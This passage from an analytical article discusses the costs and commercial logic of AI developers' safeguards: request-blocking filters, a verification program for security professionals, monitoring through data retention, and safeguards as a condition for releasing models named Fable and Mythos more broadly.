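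Anthropic's later cuts, such as the 85% reduction in biology blocks, have eased this burden, but the published figures include all interventions, whether mistaken or not. To find out how many were mistakes, someone would have to review a sample of blocked requests and judge what each user was trying to do.

Giving known professionals access is another way to reduce mistakes. Anthropic runs a verification program for security work and requires participants to let it store their data so that it can watch for misuse. A security firm can therefore give up some privacy in exchange for help with work that Anthropic might otherwise block. Companies with an exemption can use the program internally with zero data retention (ZDR), while customers on Amazon's Bedrock service need EFS.

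Better monitoring might eventually reduce blocks for everyone. OpenAI argues that seeing related requests together helps distinguish legitimate activity from misuse. For example, a question about a virus is easier to recognize as legitimate when it comes after a month of ordinary vaccine research. Anthropic says EFS does not currently change how the model behaves, so customers who turn it on do not get fewer interruptions.

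### Safeguards as a condition of release

A safeguard that annoys customers can still make money if the developer wouldn't sell the model without it. Anthropic says Fable's extra safeguards allow it to share the model more broadly than Mythos, the version of the same model that only approved partners can use.

Suppose a model would earn $100 million a year from approved partners alone and $1 billion if anyone could buy it. If its safeguards reduced those broader sales by a fifth, the developer would earn $800 million, which is $200 million less than without safeguards but $700 million more than from a restricted release. The safeguards would look like a pure loss to anyone who judged them only by customers' complaints about blocks and stored data.

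Anthropic's willingness to hold a model back seems genuine, since it restricted access to an earlier version of Mythos in April, before it had Fable to sell. But in this example customers are paying for a powerful model, not for its safeguards, and a less scrupulous developer could release the same model without safeguards and collect the full $1 billion.

The argument is stronger when a third party can stop the sale, as the US government did with its export controls on Fable 5. A developer that expects governments to do this has a commercial reason to build strong filters even if neither it nor its customers care about misuse. The strength of that reason depends on regulators, though, and it may be much weaker for a developer of open-weight models because the developer can't recall copies already downloaded.

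Anthropic evidently held less firmly to the 30-day storage rule than to the real-time filters. In June it presented the rule as part of Fable's safety architecture, but from September it sold the model to eligible companies without the rule. It never offered those companies a version without the filters.
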